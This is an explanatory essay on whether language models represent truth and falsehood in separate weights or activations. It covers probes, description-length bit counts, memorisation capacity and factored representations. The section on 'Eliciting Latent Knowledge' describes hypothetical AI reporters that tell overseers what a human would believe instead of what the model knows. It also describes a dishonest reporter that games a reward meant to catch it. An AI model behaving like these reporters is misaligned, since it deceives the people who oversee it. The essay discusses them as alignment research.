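# Do trained neural networks need separate representations of truth and falsehood?

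## What it would mean to represent truth and falsehood separately

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers train these networks on huge amounts of human writing, which is full of false statements such as mistakes, myths, lies, fiction and conspiracy theories. To predict this writing well, a network has to give high probability to false sentences where people write them. It might do this with one consistent store of facts and some way of marking a claim as false or altering the output. Or it might store false claims in weights of their own, alongside the true ones. The difference matters in practice because some researchers hope to read from a network's internals whether a sentence agrees with what the network has stored. *Standards for Belief Representations in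 LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) lists detecting deception among the uses of such a method.

### Weights, activations and probes

Given the prompt "New Orleans is in", a good model assigns high probability to "Louisiana" and almost none to "banana". During training, software feeds the network the opening of a passage and compares its prediction with the token that actually came next. It then adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to give that token a higher probability next time. The procedure includes no check on whether the passage is true, so a post from a flat-earth forum changes the numbers by the same method as an encyclopaedia article.

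Those adjustable numbers are the weights, and they normally stay fixed once training ends. The activations are the numbers the network computes from its weights and one particular input. They hold whatever the network computes about the current sentence and disappear when the run ends, so anything it retains about France from one conversation to the next is in its weights.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Within a layer, an attention step moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward step then transforms the vector at each token separately. The running vector at each token is called the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from this stream and adds its output back to it, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Whatever a layer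 adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) conjectured in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that feed-forward weights come in pairs, each made up of a key and a value. The key responds to a pattern in the text, and the value raises the probability of the tokens that tend to follow it. On this account, "The capital of France is" activates a key, and the paired value makes "Paris" more likely. A network's fact store is the set of associations that let it complete claims in this way. These associations can be false, since a link from France to Rome would be stored in the same form.

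Activations are harder to interpret. Researchers often look for directions in activation space, where moving the vector one way corresponds to changing one property of the text. In word vectors, the classic case, roughly the same step leads from "king" to "queen" as from "man" to "woman". A truth direction would be one along which true and false statements separate. Not every property has a direction. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list counterexamples such as days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. They argue that a claim about a direction is well defined only for a stated model, layer, dataset and definition of the property. For example, in a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, simple classifiers did poorly at telling white pieces from black (62–75% accuracy) but almost perfectly (99%) at telling the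 current player's pieces from the opponent's.

Such a classifier is a probe. To build one for truth, researchers run labelled statements through the network, record the activations $h$ at some layer, and fit a score of the form $h \cdot \theta + \beta$, where $\theta$ is the candidate truth direction. A successful probe shows that the information can be extracted from the activations, but not that the network uses it. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) describe a hypothetical network whose activations have two parts. A probe finds a clean picture of the world in one part, but the later layers use only the other. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also urge caution about what can be concluded from the presence of information alone. To test whether a network uses the information,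 researchers usually change the activations and observe the output. In a network trained on Amazon reviews, for example, researchers found a single neuron that tracked sentiment. When they fixed it at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they fixed it at one, it wrote positive text.

### Detecting a falsehood and producing one

A network that has stored the link from France to Paris already has what it needs to mark "The capital of France is Rome" as false, because it can retrieve Paris and detect that Rome does not match. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that truth signals arise from this sort of contrast between the network's own prediction and the stated answer. The network does not need to have stored anything about Rome being the capital of France. The same comparison would also catch Madrid, or a city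 that no one has ever named as France's capital.

When the network has read only "The capital of France is" and must predict the next word, it has no stated city to compare with Paris yet. If earlier text suggests that the writer is unreliable, the network can lower the probability of Paris, but "not Paris" fits every other city equally well. To predict Rome in particular, it needs either a stored link from France to Rome or a rule that produces Rome.

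The gap between recognizing a claim as false and being able to produce it is wider for a flat-earth theory. Its adherents describe Antarctica as a wall of ice around the rim of a disc, with a small sun circling overhead. Ordinary astronomy is enough to mark all of this as false, but the ice wall can't be derived from it. The theory's content has to come from somewhere else, though its claims are coherent enough that a network with the central ones in its weights could generate many of the others.

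Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, built both sorts of error into training text taken from Wikipedia. In one version he replaced each name with a random name of the same type. These random falsehoods follow no rule, so a network can only memorise them one at a time. In the other version he applied a single mapping throughout, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". A network can predict these coherent falsehoods once it has learned the rule. Many real errors fall in between. A question has several common wrong answers, and the selector is whatever about the topic or the writer determines which of them appears. A wrong answer is predictable to the extent that the network can learn the selector from the text.

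### Four possible arrangements

In the simplest design, the network stores a single set of factual associations and computes a mismatch signal whenever the text departs from them.

A second possibility is that the network keeps the single fact store and adds a source variable, an internal signal for the kind of speaker or document the text comes from. Ravfogel and colleagues give the example of a text claiming that the moon landing was a hoax. A network that has detected the falsehood can raise the probability that the same text will also call the Earth flat. The variable could affect the output by making the network less confident in its stored answers, or by switching on a rule that converts true answers into false ones, such as Paris into Tokyo.

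With separate stores, the weights hold both France–Paris and France–Rome, and the context determines which one supplies the answer. The false link must have its own weights and not depend on the true one, though the two need not occupy different regions of the network. The boundary with the source variable is less clear here, because representing a flat-earth speaker requires flat-earth content, which takes up weights under any design. A workable test is to delete the true association. The false answer should survive if it has its own store, but disappear if the network produced it by converting the true one.

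The last possibility is that the network has no overall picture, only many local associations tied to particular topics and wordings. Li and colleagues point out that a lookup table could predict tic-tac-toe positions perfectly without containing anything we would call a model of the game. They also define a "local world model", which works only for a limited range of inputs, and speculate that this is the most anyone can hope to find in a general-purpose system. Even the Othello network, which has a readable board, also relies on various brittle heuristics.

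| Arrangement | Weights | Activations | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact store, computed mismatch | One link per fact, none for particular falsehoods | The signal appears only once the text has supplied the answer | Flags falsehoods it never met; cannot produce a specific one reliably |
| One fact store, source variable | The same links, plus a rule or adjustment for types of source | The signal can appear before the claim begins and carries over to new topics | Answers on many topics shift together when the speaker changes |
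| Separate stores | Links for true and false answers; damage to one spares the other | In false text, the true answer need not appear at any layer | Produces specific falsehoods, the same ones each time |
| Local associations | Links tied to wording and topic | A probe fitted on one topic fails on others | Rephrased questions get contradictory answers |

These predictions are for pure cases, and a real network could well mix them, using a mismatch signal for capitals and a separate body of content for the flat Earth. Behaviour alone often won't show which mechanism a network is using. A model that answers "Rome" when playing a confused tourist could be converting a true answer, drawing on a false one, or following an association with the phrase "confused tourist". The timing of a signal is more informative. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) note in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language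 Models* that in "The city of Riga is in Latvia", nothing before "Latvia" has a truth value. A mismatch signal therefore cannot appear before that word, but a source variable can.

### Separate directions are not separate stores

Directions are found in a network's activations, while its store of facts is in the weights, and evidence about one settles little about the other. Suppose a probe finds that true statements lie along one direction and false statements along another, rather than at opposite ends of a single direction. This wouldn't show that the network stores truths and falsehoods separately, because a single fact store could produce the same result if a match between a statement and the store set off one process and a mismatch set off another.

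A network could have separate directions for true, false and neither while keeping a single store of knowledge. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, for example, look for all three signals but define them against one body of internal knowledge, $K$. They count a statement $\phi$ as true if $K$ gives it enough support, $P(\phi \mid K) \geq \zeta$, and as false if $K$ gives its negation enough support, $P(\neg\phi \mid K) \geq \xi$. If neither condition holds, they count it as neither, as with a claim about a city that never came up in training.

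A network could also store true and false claims separately and still represent them along one shared direction, with the false store pushing activations towards one end and the true store towards the other. A probe would then find a single axis and miss the duplication in the weights. Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for calling a representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence across logically related sentences, uniformity across subjects, and use by the network in producing its output. Low uniformity would be evidence for local associations, but none of the four conditions rules out a second store of false claims. Testing for one requires examining the weights, or damaging one association and checking what happens to another.

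### Three kinds of cost

People who say that one arrangement needs "less computation" may mean any of three quantities, and reducing one can increase another.

Information stored in a network's weights takes up capacity permanently, so a link from France to Rome uses some whether or not anyone ever asks about France. A thousand unrelated errors need about a thousand extra links, while a name-swapping rule needs only one entry per name, however many sentences mention that name.

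While the network runs, a truth signal or a source variable has to share the residual stream's limited dimensions with everything else the network represents. Elhage and colleagues compare these dimensions to memory or bandwidth and expect them to be in high demand, since a single feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

A computation also takes layers, or steps. A network cannot compare Paris with Rome before it has retrieved Paris, and a compound sentence takes more steps. Herrmann and Levinstein cite a finding by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark that truth probes work better at later layers as sentences become logically more complex, as one would expect if the network evaluates the parts of "A and B" before the whole. A standard transformer runs every token through the same number of layers, so a comparison uses some of a fixed depth that other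 computations could have used, without making the run longer.

A mismatch signal uses fewer weights but more layers and activation space. A stored link from France to Rome is quick to look up but permanently takes up weights. Separate stores also need some activation space, because something in the activations still has to determine which store supplies the answer.

### What "true" means in these studies

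Krestnikov remarks that "models compress text, not reality", and experiments differ in the standard of truth they use. Most probing studies use labels from the researchers, who can check on a map that "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad object that Bissau may not have appeared in the network's training data, in which case the label describes the researchers' knowledge and not the network's. A middling probe score is similarly ambiguous, because the network may lack the relevant knowledge or the probe may be weak.

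Ravfogel and colleagues define the true answer in their artificial training data as the one that is frequent for a given subject. Frequency cannot distinguish true from false in Krestnikov's main experiments, because each mathematical problem appears once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, and algebra software checks which is which. Both studies report on "truth", but they measure different properties. If nine out of ten training documents named Rome as the capital of France, "Rome" would be the true answer by the frequency definition, and a network that had learned this data well would show a mismatch at "Paris". A probing study with ordinary labels would score the same network as wrong.

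Even in ordinary text, truth is hard to separate from the properties that usually accompany it. Researchers need settled, unambiguous claims to train a probe, and Herrmann and Levinstein observe that among such claims, the true ones are largely the same as those that are easy to verify online, accepted by scientists and believed by most Westerners. "The Earth is flat" has none of these properties, so a probe that marks it as false could be tracking any of them.

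## What truths and falsehoods cost to store and compute

The usual argument for a single fact store, that it needs less storage and computation, is partly right, but its steps hold only for some kinds of falsehood. It assumes that training favours networks that predict text using few resources. It then says that true claims constrain one another, so a network can work some of them out from others instead of storing them all, while false claims come from unrelated mistakes and share no such structure. One consistent picture of the world should therefore take fewer resources than several parallel ones. However, training only loosely favours networks that use less of the relevant resources.

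### Counting bits

The minimum description length principle (MDL) gives "cheap" an exact meaning. It treats learning as compression, so the best model of some data is the one that allows the shortest complete description of them. In the simplest version, which *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* sets out, the learner picks the model $M$ that minimises

$$L(M) + L(D \mid M)$$

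$L(M)$ is the number of bits needed to write down the model, and $L(D \mid M)$ is the number needed to write down the data given the model. An outcome to which the model assigns probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so an outcome predicted with high confidence takes almost no bits and a surprising one takes many.

Suppose a corpus gives the birthplaces of 10,000 people, each born in one of 200 cities. If the birthplaces follow no pattern, each takes $\log_2 200 \approx 7.64$ bits to store, and all 10,000 take about 76,400 bits. Now suppose the corpus also names one wrong city for each person, as often as the right one. The number of bits needed to predict these errors depends on where they came from.

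If someone drew each wrong city at random, the network needs about 76,400 additional bits to store the errors. Knowing the true city rules out only one of the 200 options, which reduces the total by about 72 bits over the entire table. The total is therefore nearly the same whether the network stores the wrong cities separately or as corrections to the true ones.

If the errors follow a rule, such as "take the next city on the list", the network needs to store only the rule, which takes a small, fixed number of bits. An arbitrary one-to-one swap of the 200 cities, in which every "Paris" might become "Tokyo", takes $\log_2 200! \approx 1{,}250$ bits. Neither figure grows if the corpus expands to a million people.

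Krestnikov writes out the full cost for a corpus in which some answers come from a true theory $T_1$ and others from an alternative $T_2$:

$$L(T_1) + L(T_2) + L(\{z_i\}) + \sum_i L(a_i \mid T_{z_i})$$

The label $z_i$ records which theory supplied the answer $a_i$. If nothing in the text indicates whether the true or the false city comes next, this label takes one bit per statement, however the network stores the cities. With ten false rules and a random choice of rule for each person, the network also has to store each person's rule, which takes $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits per person, or about 33,200 bits in all. If the person's first initial determined the rule, the network could learn that relationship from the text and would not need most of these extra bits.

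Marking a stated city as false doesn't require a second table, because a single comparison with the person's true city detects any of the 199 wrong answers.

| What the network can do | Bits beyond the true table |
|---|---|
| Mark a stated birthplace as false | A fixed comparison procedure |
| Produce errors that follow "next city on the list" | A small constant |
| Produce errors from an arbitrary swap of cities | About 1,250 |
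| Produce errors from ten rules with a random choice for each person | About 33,200, plus the rules |
| Produce one random error per person | About 76,400 |

*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) proves that if each parameter holds a constant number of bits, the number of parameters needed to store facts must grow at least in proportion to the number of subjects times the logarithm of the number of possible values. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) gives a construction that stores facts in a transformer block at the best rate information theory allows, up to a constant factor.

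### Which falsehoods are worth storing

A network that stores only the true table still has to predict the false statements in the corpus. It can spread its probability over the other 199 cities, which takes about 7.64 bits every time an error appears. Storing the error in the weights takes 7.64 bits once. If each error appears once, the two options use the same number of bits. If each appears ten times, leaving the errors out of the weights adds about 764,000 bits to the data term, while the second table takes only 76,400. An ideal compressor would therefore store popular myths, such as the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, but not one-off slips.

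To show that truths share structure, the table needs a second column, because birthplaces alone have none. Suppose the corpus also gives each person's country of birth, out of 50. Storing the countries separately would take about 56,400 bits. But the city determines the country, so a list of the 200 cities and their countries is enough, and it takes about 1,130 bits. Random errors break this link, for example by putting one person in Paris, Brazil, and another in Paris, Norway. A network that has to reproduce these errors needs the full 56,400 bits for the countries again.

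Regularity makes text compressible, and coherent falsehoods can be regular too. If "Paris" becomes "Tokyo" and "France" becomes "Japan" throughout a text, the false city still determines the false country. Tolkien's Middle-earth is invented, but its map constrains what people can write about journeys across it, much as a real map would.

Some regularities are also false as general claims. "People with Icelandic surnames were born in Iceland" is a very short rule that gets many birthplaces right and others wrong. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes this tension in neural networks generally, where a preference for simple features helps with familiar kinds of data but also leads networks to rely on spurious correlations that fail elsewhere. A compressor would add an exception to the surname rule only if the exception saved more bits than it took to store.

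### How much a network can hold

The share of a network's capacity that 76,400 bits would use depends on the network's size. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much information networks store per parameter, using biographies of invented people. They gave each person a random birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, and trained GPT-2-style networks from scratch on the text. They then calculated the minimum number of bits each network must have stored to predict the facts as well as it did. Networks reached about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

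In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) isolated memorisation by training models on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each sequence carried exactly 704 bits and had no pattern to learn. They enlarged the dataset until the total amount memorised stopped rising, and found that models could memorise at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing the weights at 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

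Estimates from 2026 vary more. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tested adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train on top of an existing model. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) used two-layer transformers and random labels.

| Study | What the network had to memorise | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies, 1,000 appearances per fact | 2 |
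| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies, 100 appearances per fact | 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random token sequences | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | Random token sequences, in an adapter for Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.00 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | 0.785 |

These figures measure slightly different things, because some count facts that a network can state in new wording and others count strings it can only repeat. Several are also lower bounds. Morris and colleagues point out that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, may miss the best solution. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) argues that earlier studies reporting a fixed number of facts or bits per parameter used too little tuning and computing power to fill their networks on larger datasets. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises the 2024 and 2025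 results as 2 to 4 bits per parameter, which is accurate enough for a rough calculation.

At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, the table of random errors would occupy between 21,000 and 38,000 parameters. That is less than 0.001% of the weights in a network with 7 billion parameters. A large network would therefore save very little space by dropping ten thousand specific myths.

Storage is still limited overall. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and a training set of about 7 terabytes. At their estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter, its weights could hold about 3.6 gigabytes. The model can't memorise all of its training text, so it has to exploit shared structure somewhere. In their experiments on ordinary text, networks began to do better on unseen passages once the training data exceeded the networks' capacity. They suggest, as one explanation, that a full network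 has to share information between examples.

Song and Ye found that a network can learn a general rule before it runs out of capacity to memorise. They trained small transformers on modular division, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock with a prime number of hours. Some of the networks could have memorised every training answer, yet they generalised to unseen problems straight away. To see why, Song and Ye compared how long networks took to learn the division rule and to memorise an equally large set of random answers. The smaller networks learned the rule faster. As networks grew, memorisation sped up more than rule-learning did, and the larger ones often memorised first. If the same holds for language models, scale weakens the argument from storage and computation, because bigger networks have more room for isolated falsehoods and also memorise them faster.

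Random material can also reduce how much a network stores about useful facts. Allen-Zhu and Li ran a version in which seven-eighths of the training tokens came from junk biographies, drawn from a pool of 100 million other invented people. Most of those people never appeared in a typical run, and the network learned almost nothing about them, so the junk can't have filled up the weights. Yet the network stored up to 20 times less about the useful people when each useful fact appeared 100 times. The loss shrank to a factor of 1.3 when each useful fact appeared 1,000 times, which suggests that the junk mostly slowed learning. There was no loss when the junk described only 1,000 people over and over.

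The junk in this experiment was unrelated to the useful facts and did not contradict them, so the results are only indirect evidence about falsehoods. Still, they suggest that many one-off errors could harm a network's factual knowledge more than a few popular myths, even though the network stores the myths and not the errors. Adding a special token at the start of each useful biography cut the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, so a cue to a text's source can save a good deal of training.

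### Training does not minimise description length

The bit counts describe an ideal compressor. Language-model training minimises cross-entropy, the average number of bits needed to encode the next token using the network's predictions. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that this covers only the data term, $L(D \mid M)$, and omits the information in the weights, $L(M)$.

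Developers usually add weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, but a weight's size is a poor guide to how much information it holds. A weight of 4 is larger than a weight of 0.0371942 but takes fewer digits to write down. According to the same paper, numerically small weights can "smuggle" information into a network in this way.

*Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) studied a simple artificial language with a known network that implements the correct rule. That network was not an optimum of the usual training objectives, even with penalties on weight size, but it was an optimum when the objective was minimum description length (MDL). *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) similarly found that, for strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, penalties on weight size did less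 to prevent overfitting than a full MDL objective. Both papers used toy languages with an exact right answer, and neither result measures how far a large language model falls short of the MDL ideal.

Even an MDL learner would need a way to measure $L(M)$ for a network. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that describing the weights requires rounding them to some precision, and that the choice of precision changes the trade-off. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) notes that the prior over weights, which sets how many bits each setting takes, in effect determines what the learner favours. A gap as large as the one between 1,250 and 76,400 bits would remain under most reasonable choices of precision and prior, but smaller differences, such as whether a correction list takes fewer bits than a second table, might depend on those choices.

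Krestnikov reports that in his training runs, false rules with longer descriptions did not lose more probability to the correct answers, contrary to the graded version of the argument. The pressure towards a single store therefore seems to come indirectly, from limited capacity and from what a network learns quickest, and neither necessarily matches the bit count in a particular case.

### Staying consistent takes computation

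When countries of birth are stored compactly, the network has to retrieve a person's city of birth and then look up that city's country. A direct link from person to country takes one step instead of two but uses about fifty times as many bits. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and a large one has spare weights, so the direct link may well be the better choice. With a direct link, however, the network can contradict itself, because changing someone's stored city doesn't change their separately stored country.

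Checking whether facts are consistent takes more computation when it requires longer chains of reasoning. Stephen Cook showed in 1971 that deciding whether a set of propositional sentences (claims combined using "and", "or" and "not") can all be true together is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check whether a proposed list of true and false claims makes every sentence true, but nobody knows a method that finds such a list quickly in every case. A hundred claims have $2^{100}$ possible combinations of true and false, or about $10^{30}$. A network that had to run this check on its stored facts before each answer would need far more computation than one that looked the answer up.

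This is a worst-case result, and it counts less against a single store than it might seem to. Many everyday constraints are easy to check, such as the rule that a person has only one birthplace. A network also doesn't need to check everything whenever it runs. Much of its training text describes the same world, so its stored claims can agree because the text did. But guaranteeing that they agree, or working out every consequence when one of them changes, would take a lot of computation. This trade-off would naturally produce a store that is mostly consistent but has contradictions among its less-used claims.

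### Complexity and speed in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge"

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked whether penalties on complexity or computing time could make an AI system report what it knows. Their example is a system that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. If a thief puts a fake image in front of the camera, the predictor may have to represent the theft to predict the video correctly, while a person watching would think the diamond was safe. Developers then train an additional component, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal state, but they can train it only on cases where people know the answer.

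Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well on those cases. The direct translator reads what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. They give different answers only when the video is misleading, so both fit the training data, and which one training produces may depend on which needs less storage or computation.

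A penalty on complexity may favour either the translator or the simulator, depending on how detailed the predictor is. The translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, whereas the simulator needs a whole model of how people reason about the world, which seems more complex. But if the predictor represented the room as individual atoms, the definition of "diamond" or "person" would be very long. The definitions would get longer as the predictor became more detailed, while the model of human reasoning stayed the same size, so the simulator would eventually be simpler.

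The translator's complexity has some limit, because it only has to cover what the predictor uses. But even a translator a thousandth as complex as the predictor would eventually outgrow a human model of fixed size. The human model may also grow. If the people who judge the answers use AI assistants, a simulator has to imitate the assistants too, and they improve with the same computing power as the predictor.

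Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about penalising computing time. The simulator has to work out what a person would conclude from each video, while the translator can reuse the predictor's existing inferences. They think exact inference about the real world is implausible because some problems in it are exponentially hard, such as recovering a message from an encrypted text. But the simulator only has to match people on the training questions. If those are easy, simulation stays fast while translation gets slower as the predictor grows. They leave open whether a cleverly chosen set of hard questions could give the translator a lasting advantage.

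They also consider penalising inconsistency. People could compare the reporter's answers across many situations and notice, for example, that it reports tampering in one case and denies it in an almost identical one. A simulator that handles each case separately would fail this test. To pass, it would have to keep its answers consistent with a huge number of other cases it might face, which could take more computation than answering honestly. Their counterexample is a reporter that satisfies only the checks people can make, which might not take much computation. They describe that argument as "very far from watertight".

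Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* also discusses rewarding reporters whose answers respond more to changes in the predictor's state. A dishonest reporter could earn this reward by using the predictor's state as a random seed to choose among the stories that fit the video. Its answers would then vary with the predictor's state without reporting what the predictor represents. If simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating, the same is true of this trick.

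Language models are in some ways a harder case than the diamond example. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume that the training answers contain no errors, and note that if people ever make mistakes, training favours the simulator because it reproduces them. Human writing contains many mistakes. A language model also needs a good model of what people believe to predict what they write, so it already has the part of the simulator that takes the most storage and computation. It could keep a single accurate fact store and still need less computation to answer with what a person would say than with what is true.

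## Tracking the facts and the speaker separately

Handling false text takes up space in the residual stream as well as weights. The first part of a document often doesn't settle what the facts are or how far to trust the writer. A network could keep a probability for every combination of facts and writers, or one set of probabilities for the facts and another for the writer. The second option takes up much less of the residual stream. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, calculated how much space it saves and when it loses no information, then tested whether small transformers learn it.

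### Joint and factored representations

Shai and colleagues treat text as the output of a hidden process. The simplest case is a hidden Markov model, which has a few hidden states. At each step it emits a token and moves to a new state, with fixed probabilities. A reader sees only the tokens, so the best it can do is assign a probability to each state and update these probabilities after every token. With $d$ states there are $d$ probabilities, but only $d-1$ can vary freely because they must sum to 1. These $d-1$ numbers contain all the information in the text so far that helps predict the rest.

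Now suppose several hidden processes, or factors, run side by side, and factor $n$ has $d_n$ states. A joint representation has a probability for every combination of states, while a factored one has a separate set of probabilities for each factor:

$$D_{\text{joint}} = \left(\prod_n d_n\right) - 1 \qquad\qquad D_{\text{factored}} = \sum_n (d_n - 1)$$

Two factors with two states each need 3 dimensions in the joint form and 2 in the factored form. Ten factors with three states each need 59,048 dimensions in the joint form and 20 in the factored form.

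A factored representation gives the probability of a combination by multiplying the separate probabilities. That is correct only if the factors are independent once the reader has taken the observed tokens into account. Shai and colleagues express the condition using a matrix $T^{(x)}$ for each token $x$, whose entries give the probability of emitting $x$ while moving from one hidden state to another. If the factors start out independent, factoring loses nothing as long as every such matrix splits into one part per factor:

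$$T^{(x)} = T_1^{(x)} \otimes T_2^{(x)} \otimes \cdots \otimes T_N^{(x)}$$

Each token then updates each factor separately. Factors can still influence one another, provided the influence is visible in the tokens. For example, one factor's output might determine how the next factor behaves. The condition fails when a token has two competing explanations, such as a change in one factor or a change in another. The two factors then become correlated, and a factored representation discards the correlation. The information lost is the total correlation, which measures how far the true joint distribution is from the product of the factors' separate distributions.

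### What small transformers learned

In the main experiment, Shai and colleagues used five factors, each with a three-dimensional hidden space. At each step, every factor produced a sub-token, and the five sub-tokens were merged into one of 432 ordinary tokens. The transformer received only the merged tokens, with nothing to indicate that each had five parts. A joint representation would need $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions, and a factored one would need $5 \times 2 = 10$.

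They measured how many dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations after the last layer. The number was about 100 before training, fell sharply during training, and then levelled off at 11. A joint representation would have needed 135 by the same measure. This network's residual stream had only 120 dimensions, too few for the joint representation, but networks with 480 dimensions also learned the factored one.

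The factors also occupied nearly separate directions. To find the directions for one factor, the researchers varied its sub-tokens and held the other four factors fixed. The five sets of directions needed a total of 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when pooled, so they overlapped slightly.

Part of this result may follow from how a transformer produces its output. The last step exponentiates a linear readout of the activations to get probabilities, so the readout has to supply log-probabilities, and the log-probabilities of independent factors add. Perfect prediction in this experiment therefore requires at most 12 dimensions at the output, whatever the earlier layers do. The token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, are better evidence for a general tendency to factor. They also had only about 12 significant dimensions, so the network had separated the sub-tokens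 before any layer ran.

In a second experiment, each factor's behaviour depended on the previous factor's output. The condition for lossless factoring still held, and the networks again ended up with about 10 dimensions.

Shai and colleagues then broke the condition by replacing some tokens with random ones. A surprising token might carry information about the five factors or be noise, and because the reader can't tell which, the reader's beliefs about the factors become correlated. At every noise level, the networks collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With up to 5% noise, they stayed near 10. With 10% or more, they gradually added dimensions and predicted better as a result.

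The paper interprets the early collapse as a built-in bias toward factoring, even when this reduces accuracy. A more modest explanation is that the factored approximation provides most of the available improvement and is quick to learn. Either way, the networks did not start with a joint representation and compress it later. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time, showed the same tendency more weakly. One with a 64-dimensional state used about 16 dimensions.

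### Applying the result to truth

Shai and colleagues did not test truth or speakers, so applying their result here is an inference. Three yes-or-no facts give 8 possible states of the world. With three kinds of speaker, such as a careful reporter, a joker and a conspiracy theorist, there are 24 combinations, so the joint form needs 23 dimensions, while the factored form needs $7 + 2 = 9$.

The gap widens quickly as the number of facts grows. With 20 yes-or-no facts and the same three kinds of speaker, the joint form needs 3,145,727 dimensions, while a fully factored form needs 22 if the facts are also independent of one another. No residual stream has millions of dimensions, so a network that tracks many uncertain facts has to simplify the joint form in some way.

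The factored form resembles a single fact store with a source variable, but it describes only the activations, so the weights could still contain separate stores.

### When a claim links the fact to the speaker

The inference is weaker when the network's information doesn't settle whether a claim is true. Suppose a fact has probability 0.5, and a speaker is honest with probability 0.8 and otherwise asserts the opposite of the truth. If the speaker asserts the fact, either it is true and the speaker is honest, which had a prior probability of $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$, or it is false and the speaker is dishonest, which had a prior probability of $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$. Dividing each by their total gives updated probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

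| Combination | Correct probability | Factored estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fact true, speaker honest | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Fact true, speaker dishonest | 0 | 0.16 |
| Fact false, speaker honest | 0 | 0.16 |
| Fact false, speaker dishonest | 0.20 | 0.04 |

A factored representation correctly assigns probability 0.8 to the fact and 0.8 to the speaker's honesty. But it multiplies them to get 0.64 for the probability that the fact is true and the speaker is honest, when the correct answer is 0.8. The error matters if a trustworthy source later shows that the fact is false. The speaker must then have been dishonest, so a good predictor would assign a higher probability to further false statements from them. A network that stored only the two separate probabilities would lower the fact's probability and leave the speaker's honesty at 0.8.

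The lost correlation is 0.72 bits if the dishonest speaker always lies, and 0.27 bits if the speaker picks between the true and false statements at random.

Most of the problem disappears when the network already knows the fact. If the network starts out 99% sure of the fact and the speaker agrees, the loss is only about 0.03 bits. If the speaker disagrees, the loss is about 0.24 bits, because the network may still be wrong. With complete certainty the loss is zero, since the claim carries information only about the speaker. The loss is also zero when the speaker's reliability is known, because the claim then carries information only about the fact. A network that has already judged a writer's reliability from earlier statements on familiar subjects can therefore track the facts and the writer separately, with little loss, when the writer moves on to unfamiliar subjects.

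A network may not need the full joint form to keep the correlations, either. Suppose one speaker makes ten unfamiliar claims on unrelated subjects. The joint form needs $2^{11} - 1 = 2{,}047$ dimensions, and the factored form needs 11. But the claims are linked only through the speaker, so 21 numbers describe the situation exactly. One is the probability that the speaker is honest, and the other 20 are the probabilities that each claim is true if the speaker is honest and if the speaker is not. In effect, the network would keep two sets of probabilities for the claims in its activations while it read the document, one for each kind of speaker.

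Shai and colleagues came closest to studying an unreliable speaker in their noise experiment, but the noise affected each token independently, whereas a dishonest speaker usually stays dishonest. If the analogy holds, a network would first learn to treat facts and speakers as independent, then add dimensions for the links between them only where doing so improved prediction enough.

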